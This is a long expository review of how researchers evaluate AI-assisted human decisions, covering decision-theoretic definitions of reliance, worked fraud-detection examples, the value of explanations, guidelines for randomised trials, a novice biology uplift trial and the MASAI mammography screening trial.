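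These measures can make useful advice look harmful. Suppose an AI suggests the wrong diagnosis and the doctor, now unsure, orders another test that reveals the right one. In a clinic, the AI's advice may have helped the patient, but it would count as misleading in an experiment where the doctor can only name a diagnosis. The measures also miss partial reliance, such as when a doctor follows only part of a treatment recommendation because the case is urgent.

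Artificial studies can also make useless advice look helpful. A doctor may pay attention to an AI's recommendation when an experimenter presents it before the decision, but in the hospital the same recommendation may appear only after the doctor has entered the order. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians also use explanations for purposes other than making the decision, such as communicating with patients or justifying a decision to colleagues.

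Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to decide which behaviour they care about and then build the most realistic experiment that can measure it. Radiologists, for example, could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's. Researchers could simulate conversations between doctors and patients to test whether the AI helps them communicate. Sivaraman and colleagues also recommend letting clinicians explore working systems before researchers choose what to measure. When they did this with intensive-care clinicians, they found that the AI's treatment recommendations largely didn't match what the clinicians expected, and turned to other roles for AI. They would keep trust and reliance measures where these fit the work.

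*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its examples show that standard measures can miss benefits, but not how often they do. The extra test in the diagnosis example might have been an expensive delay for a healthy patient, and an explanation that helps a doctor justify a decision will do so even when the decision is wrong. Researchers who adopt broader measures must count these harms as well as the benefits.

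### The costs of realism

Realistic studies are slow and small. Fraud analysts had to take time away from their normal work to participate, and the second fraud study used all three analysts available at the merchant. With so few people, the researchers randomised transactions instead of analysts, so they couldn't test whether explanations help beginners more than experienced staff.

Working inside a real organisation also limits what researchers can test. Jesus and colleagues weren't allowed to modify the merchant's model, so they could add explanations to it but couldn't compare it with a simpler model that analysts could read directly. The experiment still differed from the analysts' real job. In interviews after the second study, they said they normally learn from continuing feedback on their decisions, which they didn't get during the experiment.

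The results may apply only to the setting that produced them. Sivaraman and colleagues don't expect findings to carry over even between different roles for AI in medicine, such as giving a second opinion like a colleague and interrupting like an alarm. A merchant deciding whether to show explanations to its own analysts needs a local result, but a researcher who wants to know when explanations help in general needs many such studies. Their results will be hard to combine when one study measures dollars lost at a merchant and another measures the precision of outreach in a county.

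## The case for defining the decision problem first

A researcher who reports that people relied too much on an AI implies that those people could have done better. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can call decisions flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Using a real task and real users doesn't guarantee that participants have this information. Fraud analysts who review real transactions for a study may still not know whether the researcher wants them to catch fraud, keep honest customers or get the most answers right.

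The best decision here is the best one the participant could make with what they knew. Hullman and colleagues use the example of someone who sees a weather forecast and takes an umbrella. If rain was likely enough to make the umbrella worth carrying, taking it was the right decision even if the day stayed dry. A researcher who judges decisions only by their outcomes would count it as a mistake.

### The parts of a decision problem

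Hullman and colleagues take their definition from statistical decision theory and the economics of information. A decision problem has five parts.

| Part | Meaning | Fraud example |
|---|---|---|
| State, θ | the unknown fact that matters | fraudulent or legitimate |
| Signal, *v* | the information the person sees | a high or low fraud score |
| Data-generating model, π | how often each signal occurs with each state | how many fraudulent and legitimate transactions get each score |
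| Action set, *A* | the options | approve or decline |
| Scoring rule, *S*(*a*, θ) | how good action *a* is in state θ | dollars gained or lost |

An ideal decision-maker starts from the base rate and uses the signal to form a posterior belief, meaning an updated probability *q* for each state:

*q*(θ) = π(*v*, θ) ÷ Σ π(*v*, θ′)

Here π(*v*, θ) is the probability that this signal and this state occur together, and the sum runs over all possible states θ′. The optimal action is the one with the highest expected score under that belief:

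optimal action = arg max over *a* in *A* of Σ *q*(θ) × *S*(*a*, θ)

Suppose 150 of 1,000 transactions are fraudulent, and 90 of the fraudulent ones and 210 of the legitimate ones have high scores. The probability that a high-scoring transaction is fraudulent is then 90 ÷ 300, or 30%. For a low-scoring transaction, it is 60 ÷ 700, or about 9%.

### Adding an expert to the options

Suppose approving a legitimate sale earns the merchant $20, approving a fraud costs $80, and declining earns nothing. The analyst may also be able to ask an expert, who is always right and costs $10 per case. For a high-scoring transaction, the expected scores are as follows.

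| Action | If legitimate | If fraudulent | Expected score at 30% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | $20 | −$80 | −$10 |
| Decline | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ask the expert | $10 | −$10 | $4 |

If the analyst can only approve or decline, they should decline. If the expert is available, they should ask, even though they still believe the chance of fraud is 30%. If the researcher counts only right answers and the expert is unavailable, they should approve, because the transaction is probably legitimate. Three analysts with the same belief could therefore choose three different actions, and each action could be right for the problem that analyst thought they had to solve.

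Good decisions can also score badly on accuracy. An analyst who has no expert to ask and declines all 300 high-scoring transactions turns away 210 honest customers, so 70% of these decisions are wrong. Yet with these payoffs, nobody who sees only the score could get a better result on average.

Approving a low-scoring transaction earns $11.43 on average, while asking the expert about it earns $8.29, so the expert isn't worth consulting about every transaction. The belief at which asking becomes worthwhile depends on the cost of each error and of the expert's time.

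### What participants need to know

Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary study of whether explanations make people over-rely on AI. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights after seeing the flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the model's confidence. The researchers tell participants that the model is 80% accurate and deduct $0.50 for each wrong decision. They don't say how often flights are delayed, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which outcome the model predicted.

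Suppose the model predicts delays for 200 of 1,000 flights and is right about 80 of them. It predicts that the other 800 will be on time and is right about 720. Its accuracy is 80%, but a flight with a delay warning has only a 40% chance of being delayed, so booking it is the better choice. A participant who thinks the warnings are 80% reliable will refuse to book. The researchers would count most of these refusals as over-reliance, even though the participant used the information provided sensibly. They could avoid this problem by showing the probability of a delay directly, or by letting participants study past flights with the model's predictions and the outcomes.

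Once participants have enough information, researchers can ask why they fall short of the best possible score. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss:

- **Prior loss** comes from starting with the wrong base rate. An analyst who believes that half of all transactions are fraudulent would put the chance of fraud after a high score at 71%, and would decline instead of asking the expert. This costs the merchant $4 on average.
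- **Receiver loss** comes from misreading the signal, such as mistaking a high score for a low one.
- **Updating loss** comes from giving the signal too much or too little weight.
- **Optimisation loss** comes from choosing the wrong action for one's belief. An analyst who correctly estimates a 30% chance of fraud but approves the transaction costs the merchant $14 compared with asking the expert.

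Participants may also misunderstand the instructions, so a test for any one of these losses partly tests whether they understood the task.

Hullman and colleagues also want researchers to evaluate people by the same scoring rule used to pay them. If researchers pay analysts for accuracy but evaluate them by the dollar value of their decisions, they will count some choices as mistakes even though those choices earned the analysts the most pay.

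Researchers can instead ask people for probabilities and pay them by a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to score highest by reporting what they believe. One such rule is 1 − (*p* − θ)², where *p* is the reported probability of fraud and θ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 30% expects to score 0.79 by reporting 30% and 0.70 by reporting zero. Under the rule 1 − |*p* − θ|, which isn't proper, the same person expects 0.58 for reporting 30% and 0.70 for reporting zero, so exaggerating raises their expected score. Honest probabilities are useful because researchers can combine them with any set of payoffs afterwards, including payoffs for asking an expert.

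### What 46 studies told their participants

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, drawn from a survey by Lai and others, to see how often researchers meet this standard. Nearly all the studies appeared between 2018 and 2021. Seven concerned perceptions or matters of taste, such as film recommendations, where there is no right answer. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions.

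| Could participants have worked out the best response? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| Unclear from the publication | 4 |
| No | 25 |

At most 10 of the 39 studies (26%) are therefore known to have given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, reported an earlier count of 6 out of 35 (17%), which is now out of date.

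A study counted as well defined if it met three conditions. The task had to have a true answer that participants were uncertain about, participants had to have enough information about the data-generating model, and the scoring rule had to give a clear score to every possible response. Two authors divided the studies, coded their shares independently and discussed the difficult cases. Because they didn't both code every study, they couldn't report how often two coders would agree.

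The coding leniently counted flat payment as a clear scoring rule. The rule is clear, but it makes every answer equally good for participants, who earn the same whatever they answer. Fourteen of the 39 studies paid a flat rate. Only seven consistently evaluated people by the rule used to pay them. Only four did this and also gave participants a well-defined problem in every condition, according to the study-by-study table in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024), an earlier version of the paper.

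The other studies may still have produced useful results. If researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI, and the people with it are more accurate, the researchers can conclude that the AI improved accuracy. Hullman and colleagues object only to the further claim that people without the AI decided badly, when the researchers hadn't told those people what deciding well would involve.

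### Measuring reliance against the best possible choice

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same reasoning to reliance. They think the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, which depend on whether each piece of advice was right, lead to contradictions. If a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the loss in such cases came from accepting wrong advice, and so diagnose over-reliance.

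Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The reliance level equals the switch fraction when people decide before seeing the advice. The researchers compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and then picks one of the two.

Suppose an analyst and an AI both judge 100 transactions and earn one point for each right answer. They agree on 60 and are right about 50 of those. They disagree on the other 40, so one of them must be right each time. The AI is right in 80% of the 20 disagreements that involve foreign cards, but in only 30% of the 20 that involve domestic cards. The analyst alone would score 68.

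| Quantity | Policy | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline, *R*₀ | always follow the AI, the better of the two | 72 |
| Rational benchmark, *R* | follow the AI on foreign cards and the analyst on domestic ones | 80 |
| Benchmark at the analyst's reliance level, *R*ₘ | follow the AI in all 20 foreign disagreements and 10 domestic ones | 76 |
| Actual performance, *B* | follow the AI in 18 foreign disagreements and 12 domestic ones | 74 |

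The ideal reliance level is 50%, because the AI is the better guide in half of the disagreements. The analyst follows it in 30 of the 40, a level of 75%, and so over-relies. Guo and colleagues measure what this costs as a share of the possible gain over the baseline, which is eight points here:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 4 ÷ 8 = 50%

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀) = 2 ÷ 8 = 25%

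The analyst loses half of the possible gain by following the AI too often, and another quarter by following it on the wrong transactions. These problems may need different remedies. Telling the analyst how accurate the AI is overall might reduce the reliance loss, while an explanation showing how poorly the AI performs on domestic cards might reduce the discrimination loss.

Even the ideal decision-maker in this example accepts wrong advice on four foreign cards and rejects correct advice on six domestic ones. Under the usual definitions, these are over-reliance and under-reliance, though nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

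The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and others (2021), in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement. Bansal and others suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did over-rely on it, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust it less would have helped little.

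They also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. Researchers could discover this before recruiting for the main study by running a small pilot and calculating the benchmark.

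The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. No two hotel reviews are the same, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right about identical reviews. If they treat each review as its own category, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows in advance who will be right, so the estimate is an upper bound. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results. They then grouped similar cases to get a lower bound, and their conclusions held.

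A more serious limitation for the fraud desk is that the ideal decision-maker can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. An analyst who escalated the right transactions could score more than 80 points, which is supposed to be the highest possible score. Guo and colleagues recognise that a two-way choice doesn't suit every real decision, but their example is numerical estimates, not escalation. Hullman and colleagues' general definition does allow a third option.

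If researchers instead ask analysts for probabilities and calculate which transactions they should escalate, the results may not show which ones the analysts would escalate. Guo and colleagues' third reanalysis examined a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which participants gave both a probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. The probabilities didn't translate consistently into predictions, and participants did better on the probability task.

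### What an explanation is worth

The same benchmark can be used to calculate the value of a signal, which is the best expected score with it minus the best expected score without it. On the fraud desk, an analyst who can't see the fraud score and can't ask the expert should approve everything, which earns $5 per transaction on average. With the fraud score, the best policy earns $8, so the fraud score is worth $3 per transaction.

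The score's value changes when the analyst can also pay $10 to ask the expert about a transaction. Without the score, the best policy is to ask about every transaction, which earns $7. With the score, the analyst asks only about the high-scoring ones and earns $9.20, so the score is worth $2.20. If the expert costs $13, the score is worth $3.30, because the analyst can use it to choose which transactions justify the expense. A researcher who leaves out the expert could therefore overstate or understate the score's value.

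Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply this idea to explanations. A method such as SHAP calculates its explanation from the case's features and the model's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has both learns nothing more from the explanation. It can help only people who don't make full use of this information, for example by drawing their attention to something they would have missed.

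They therefore score explanations in three stages, where *R* is the best expected score with the information in brackets:

theoretic value = *R*(features) − *R*(no information)

human-complementary value = *R*(features) − *R*(people's own decisions)

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it measures how much anyone could gain by telling cases apart. If it is small, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations. In one example, the decision is whether to perform a biopsy. Performing one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not performing one always scores 0.5. Using hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best score possible without information about individual patients.

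The human-complementary value excludes information that people's decisions already reflect. Researchers can estimate it from a pilot study without explanations, and can also calculate how much of it a particular explanation conveys. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment that compares people's decisions with and without the explanation.

Defining the decision problem first helps show why explanations work on some tasks and not others. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, people were poor at spotting fakes, and heatmaps highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In two tasks from Bansal and others, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, the effects of explanations ranged from −2 to +1 points. Those explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected.

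In the hotel-review study, however, heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The confidence interval was 3 to 10 points, which overlaps the interval of 7 to 13 for the real heatmaps. Much of the benefit may have come from something other than which words were highlighted.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the value of information to design a new explanation method, ILIV-SHAP. SHAP shows which features moved the model's prediction, while ILIV-SHAP highlights the features that make the prediction useful to someone who has already formed their own judgement. Researchers need a sample of people's unaided decisions before they can calculate this.

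They tested it on 421 online participants, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates with an AI's help. One of the two AI models used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants, so its predictions drew on information that people couldn't work out for themselves. With this model's prediction alone, participants' average error fell by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP made no clear difference (5.88 points), but with both SHAP and the new highlights, the error fell by 6.94 points. The other model was about equally accurate but used only features that participants could interpret. With its prediction, SHAP and the highlights, the error fell by only 5.31 points. The researchers had built the first model's advantage into the task, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept.

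*ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to text. It uses the value of complementary information as a training objective, so that a language model learns to point out useful signals that decision-makers have missed.

### Objections and replies

Hullman and colleagues argue that people don't bring their real goals into an experiment. A traveller studies a flight's details carefully when a delay would mean missing a wedding, but a study participant faces no such consequence. Some researchers leave the goal vague on purpose, because real goals are vague and people in real life rely on their own experience. But without a stated goal, each participant will guess at one, and the mixture of guesses may not resemble real behaviour.

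When researchers are unsure how to weigh different errors, they can repeat the analysis under many scoring rules. If one explanation is worth more than another under every rule, they don't need to choose a single rule.

A clinical researcher who commented on Hullman's blog post raised a harder case. When a hospital patient's condition worsens, staff can do anything from hanging a bag of fluids to calling the emergency team, and nobody can observe what would have happened if they had acted differently. Hullman and colleagues' definition is difficult to apply here because it requires a true state against which researchers can score each action.

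It is also harder to tell whether a study is well defined when its participants are professionals, such as fraud analysts who may already know the merchant's costs and base rate. Hullman and colleagues warn that a researcher who relies on such knowledge is also testing whether participants' beliefs match the study's data. An analyst who assumes the usual 15% fraud rate will seem too trusting in a batch where the true rate is 50%. One solution is to record people's judgements before they see the advice and treat these as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do in their work on reliance.

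Another objection is that payment may not change how people behave, and the evidence is mixed. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants without a special bonus accepted the AI's suggestion without attempting the problem 51% of the time. Two bonus schemes cut this to 13% and 20%, but participants also followed the AI less where it was better than they were. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), higher stakes did not significantly change two measures of appropriate reliance, and participants facing them tended, if anything, to accept wrong advice more often.

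Hullman and colleagues point out that payment should have little effect when the signal barely improves a participant's expected earnings. Their argument doesn't depend on payment, because participants need to know how the researcher will judge them even if no money is involved. The argument also doesn't assume that people are rational. It uses the ideal decision-maker as a standard for measuring their performance, not as a prediction of what they will do.

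Descriptive research has other aims, such as finding out what analysts value or how they use a new tool. Hullman and colleagues don't object to it unless the researchers then call people's decisions biased. It can also help researchers design a better experiment. They could interview analysts and managers about the cost of a blocked customer or an hour of a senior colleague's time, then give those costs to the participants in a later study.

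A well-defined problem can still be the wrong one. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts in which participants earn money if their candidate wins, but their own votes don't affect the result. If the researchers explained this clearly and charged a small fee for voting, participants would do best never to vote. The problem would be well defined, but the number of votes would show only how many participants were confused. Similarly, researchers could tell fraud analysts the exact payoffs for approving and declining and still learn little about a job in which analysts can also escalate.

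## The case for randomised trials, and the guidelines written for them

Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised trial can show whether an AI made people more accurate, even if the participants didn't know enough to work out the best decision. This is the main question for the researchers who run such trials. A merchant or a government deciding whether to introduce an AI system wants to know what will change when people get it.

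Comparing people who already use an AI with people who don't can't show whether the AI improves their decisions. Suppose half of a merchant's analysts are experienced and right 85% of the time, the other half are new and right 70% of the time, and the AI makes no difference to anyone. If 80% of the experienced analysts and 20% of the new ones choose to use it, the users will be right 82% of the time and the non-users 73%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from who chose the AI. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), chance decides who gets the AI, so the groups should be about equal in experience and everything else, and researchers can attribute a difference in average results to the AI.

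Researchers who study general-purpose AI often call these trials human uplift studies. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, point out that "uplift" implies an improvement, although the effect can be zero or negative. Organisations also use the word in different ways. OpenAI, for example, has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

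### Five principles

Kelly and colleagues want a common standard for these trials. They take four kinds of validity from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments, and add a fifth principle about openness.

| Principle | Question | How a fraud trial could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the measure capture what the study makes claims about? | Researchers claim that decisions improved, but measure only speed |
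| Internal validity | Did the AI cause the difference? | Analysts in the control group look at a colleague's AI output |
| External validity | For whom, and where, does the result hold? | Researchers test new recruits and apply the result to senior analysts |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is there an effect, how large is it, and how certain? | Researchers test 12 measures and report only the one that improved |
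| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can other people check the work? | Researchers don't report which model they used |

Random assignment mainly helps with internal validity, but it can't make up for a poor measure. As Kelly and colleagues point out, a causal effect on an invalid measure isn't evidence that the AI had the claimed effect.

### What the guidelines require

They turn the principles into 33 guidelines, which researchers can use to plan a trial and reviewers can use to judge one.

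Before the trial begins, researchers should name a single primary outcome, or a combination of outcomes with justified weights, that fits the decision the trial will inform. On the fraud desk this could be the money kept minus the cost of senior colleagues' time. They should also say in advance how large an effect would matter in practice, given what the AI costs and how widely people will use it. They must score work done with and without the AI by the same criteria, or they may be tempted to redefine quality after seeing what the AI does well. People who grade the work shouldn't know which group produced it, and researchers should run a pilot to check that the task isn't so easy or so hard that the AI can't affect the score. They should also record harms in both groups, including over-reliance and loss of skill.

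The conditions should be identical except for access to the AI. The control group may have no tool, a placebo interface, a different tool or whatever people normally use, provided the researchers justify the choice. Another guideline says that the control group should have the same screen as the AI group, with the AI features disabled. This makes it easier to attribute a difference to the AI, but a merchant replacing its old screen with one that has a better layout and an AI score wants to know the effect of the whole change.

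Kelly and colleagues want researchers to describe participants by their expertise in the task and their AI literacy, meaning how well they can use AI tools. Researchers should measure both before randomising. In trials with fewer than 500 people, they should randomise within groups of similar people, so that one arm doesn't get most of the experts by chance. Testing whether the AI helps novices more than experts requires about four times as many participants as detecting its average effect.

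The AI should stay the same throughout the trial. Providers sometimes update a model without telling its users, so researchers should use a fixed version where they can and report the version, settings and prompts.

They also need to track who actually uses the AI. Suppose a merchant gives half of its analysts access, 60% of them use it, and using it raises accuracy by 10 percentage points. The average gain in that group is six points. If 20% of the control group secretly use the same AI, the control group gains two points, and the measured effect falls to four. Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting this four-point difference as the main result, because it compares the groups as randomised. This is called an intention-to-treat analysis. As a further check, researchers can divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in use:

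effect of use = 4 points ÷ (60% − 20%) = 10 points

The calculation assumes that access affects only the people who use the AI. It fails if they pass on good advice to their colleagues, in which case researchers should randomise whole teams instead of individuals.

### A stricter threshold, and degrees of openness

For novel claims about an AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues lower the usual significance threshold for p-values from 0.05 to 0.005. Suppose researchers test 1,000 AI tools, of which 100 have a real effect, and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at either threshold. They will detect about 80 real effects. At the usual threshold, they will also report about 45 false ones, so 36% of their positive results will be wrong. At the stricter threshold, they will report four or five false ones, or about 5% of their positive results.

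A threshold of 0.005 would require larger trials, however. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 2,120 decisions in each arm instead of 1,250. Without the extra decisions, the chance of detecting the effect would fall from 80% to about 50%. Kelly and colleagues allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people in each group. They also want researchers to report exact p-values and describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, rather than treat 0.005 as a simple pass mark.

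How strongly researchers may state their conclusions should also depend on how much others can check. At Level 1, researchers disclose what they did, and at Level 2 they share their data, code and materials. At Level 3, an independent party verifies that these are complete and that the code produces the reported results. Level 4 covers repeating the same analysis on the same data, trying other reasonable analyses on that data, and repeating the study with new participants. Kelly and colleagues cite large projects in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. Even a good trial would have difficulty reaching Level 2 if a merchant refused to release its transactions.

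Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework makes studies better, and that small teams may struggle to afford it.

### What practitioners find difficult

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies of language models. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. Six were about biology or biological risk, and others were about software, cybersecurity and medicine. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At their significance threshold, a trial with 110 people split evenly between two arms would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.4.

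Paskov and colleagues group the difficulties into nine challenges, match them to nine proposed solutions, and judge how far each challenge is specific to language models. The table gives one or two of the solutions for each challenge.

| Challenge | Specific to language models? | Proposed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of what people could do | Familiar, but worse | Shared libraries of tasks |
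| Choosing a control when AI is everywhere | Usual remedies fall short | Agreed conventions for controls |
| Recruiting the right people | Familiar, but worse | Studying staged product launches; piloting with AI agents |
| Differences in AI literacy | Usual remedies fall short | Training participants, or grouping them by skill |
| Models that change during the study | Yes | Access to fixed versions |
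| Controls using AI, or learning from those who do | Usual remedies fall short | Monitoring and separating the groups |
| Participants' expectations of AI | Usual remedies fall short | Further analysis afterwards |
| Secrecy about methods | Familiar, but worse | Fuller reports for approved readers; expert advisory boards |
| Applying results to later models and users | Familiar, but worse | Shared tasks and agreed baselines |

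Unlike a drug, a language model can change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone in the AI group gets the new version at once, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system. If only some of them get it, the group isn't all receiving the same treatment.

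Control groups are hard to set up because AI is now part of ordinary tools. If researchers ban all AI, the control group's working conditions may not resemble any real workplace, but if they allow ordinary search, participants may get AI-written answers. Participants can also easily get a language model on their own, which they can rarely do with an experimental drug. Paying people for good performance makes the task more realistic but also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants could admit to using AI without penalty and researchers could exclude their data.

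AI literacy also changes over time, so a novice who gets no benefit today might benefit from the same model after six months' practice. Researchers can train everyone first, but then the result applies to trained users. Participants also usually know that they are using an AI, so some of the effect may come from what they expect of it. That is a problem for measuring what the model can do, but less of a problem for an employer, whose staff will have expectations as well.

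The challenge most like the fraud desk's missing escalation option is that studies restrict what participants can do. In studies of misuse, researchers can usually test only a few of the many routes an attacker could take, and finding no effect on one route doesn't rule out an effect on another. Paskov and colleagues think such restrictions are often unavoidable, and defensible only if researchers state them clearly and fit them to the question. An interviewee from a cybersecurity study said of unrealistic tasks, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift".

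Some of the remedies conflict. Larger trials with stricter thresholds take longer, so the model is more likely to change, and the question to go out of date, before they finish. Paskov and colleagues would therefore base policy on several studies with different designs instead of one definitive trial. Their own sample is limited, since only 16 of the 53 experts they approached took part, and only one of those worked at an AI company.

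### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do difficult laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Hong also worked on Paskov and colleagues' interview study.

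The design dealt with several of the problems that Paskov and colleagues describe. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before randomisation, so the training couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group on the devices and the network. Even so, four of the 76 people in that group reported some AI use, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions. The participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples didn't. Participants used pseudonyms, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples.

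OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the trial, and everyone in the AI group got access to them. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models as they changed, and newer models have since replaced them.

| Completed the three central tasks | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
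| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only nine people completed all three tasks, four with language models and five without. The difference wasn't significant, but that is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with models runs from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that even if the models had tripled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 73% chance of detecting the effect.

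The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group and 55% of the control group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Both p-values are well above 0.005. The first comparison, which is by intention to treat, deserves more weight because the people who kept attending may have differed between the groups.

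Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. In an analysis devised after the trial, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Counting only finished tasks had hidden some progress. How much that progress matters depends on the study's purpose. A novice who gets further in eight weeks might finish in twelve, but a government worried about misuse has less reason to fear someone who never gets past the cloning.

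The chat logs helped explain the results. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the models. For assembling DNA, the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so although the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, it asked for the right ones about as often. People who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, but how much each person used the models wasn't randomised. Struggling participants may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

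Participants chose their own methods and materials and could attempt each task as often as they liked. However, the researchers blocked email and messaging, and participants could read online forums but not post in them, so they could not escalate a problem to another person. This suited the scenario of a novice working without human help, but the result may not hold for someone who can ask a trained friend.

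### Counting cancers after screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a change to the whole screening process in normal use. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist and high-risk scans went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas, but it didn't clear any woman by itself.

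*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result for about 106,000 women. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Counting these cancers is a better guide to patients' health than measuring how often radiologists agree with the software, but researchers have to wait for the cancers to appear.

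| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (100% minus the false positive rate) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less effective than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is within the limit, the AI-supported process passed. The confidence interval also includes no difference, so the trial didn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

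The process reduced reading by 44%, to an average of about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, according to an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. For a screening programme short of radiologists, similar results with far less reading may be reason enough to adopt the AI. A study that measured only accuracy would have missed this benefit.

The rise in sensitivity needs more care. According to the panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity is the number found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

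with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%, close to the reported 73.8%

If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 in the AI group, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer interval cancers. Finding more cancers helps patients if early treatment prevents harm, but some cancers would never have caused any. The panel considers overdiagnosis an unlikely explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would test this better, because if the AI mostly found cancers earlier, the control group should gradually catch up in total diagnoses.

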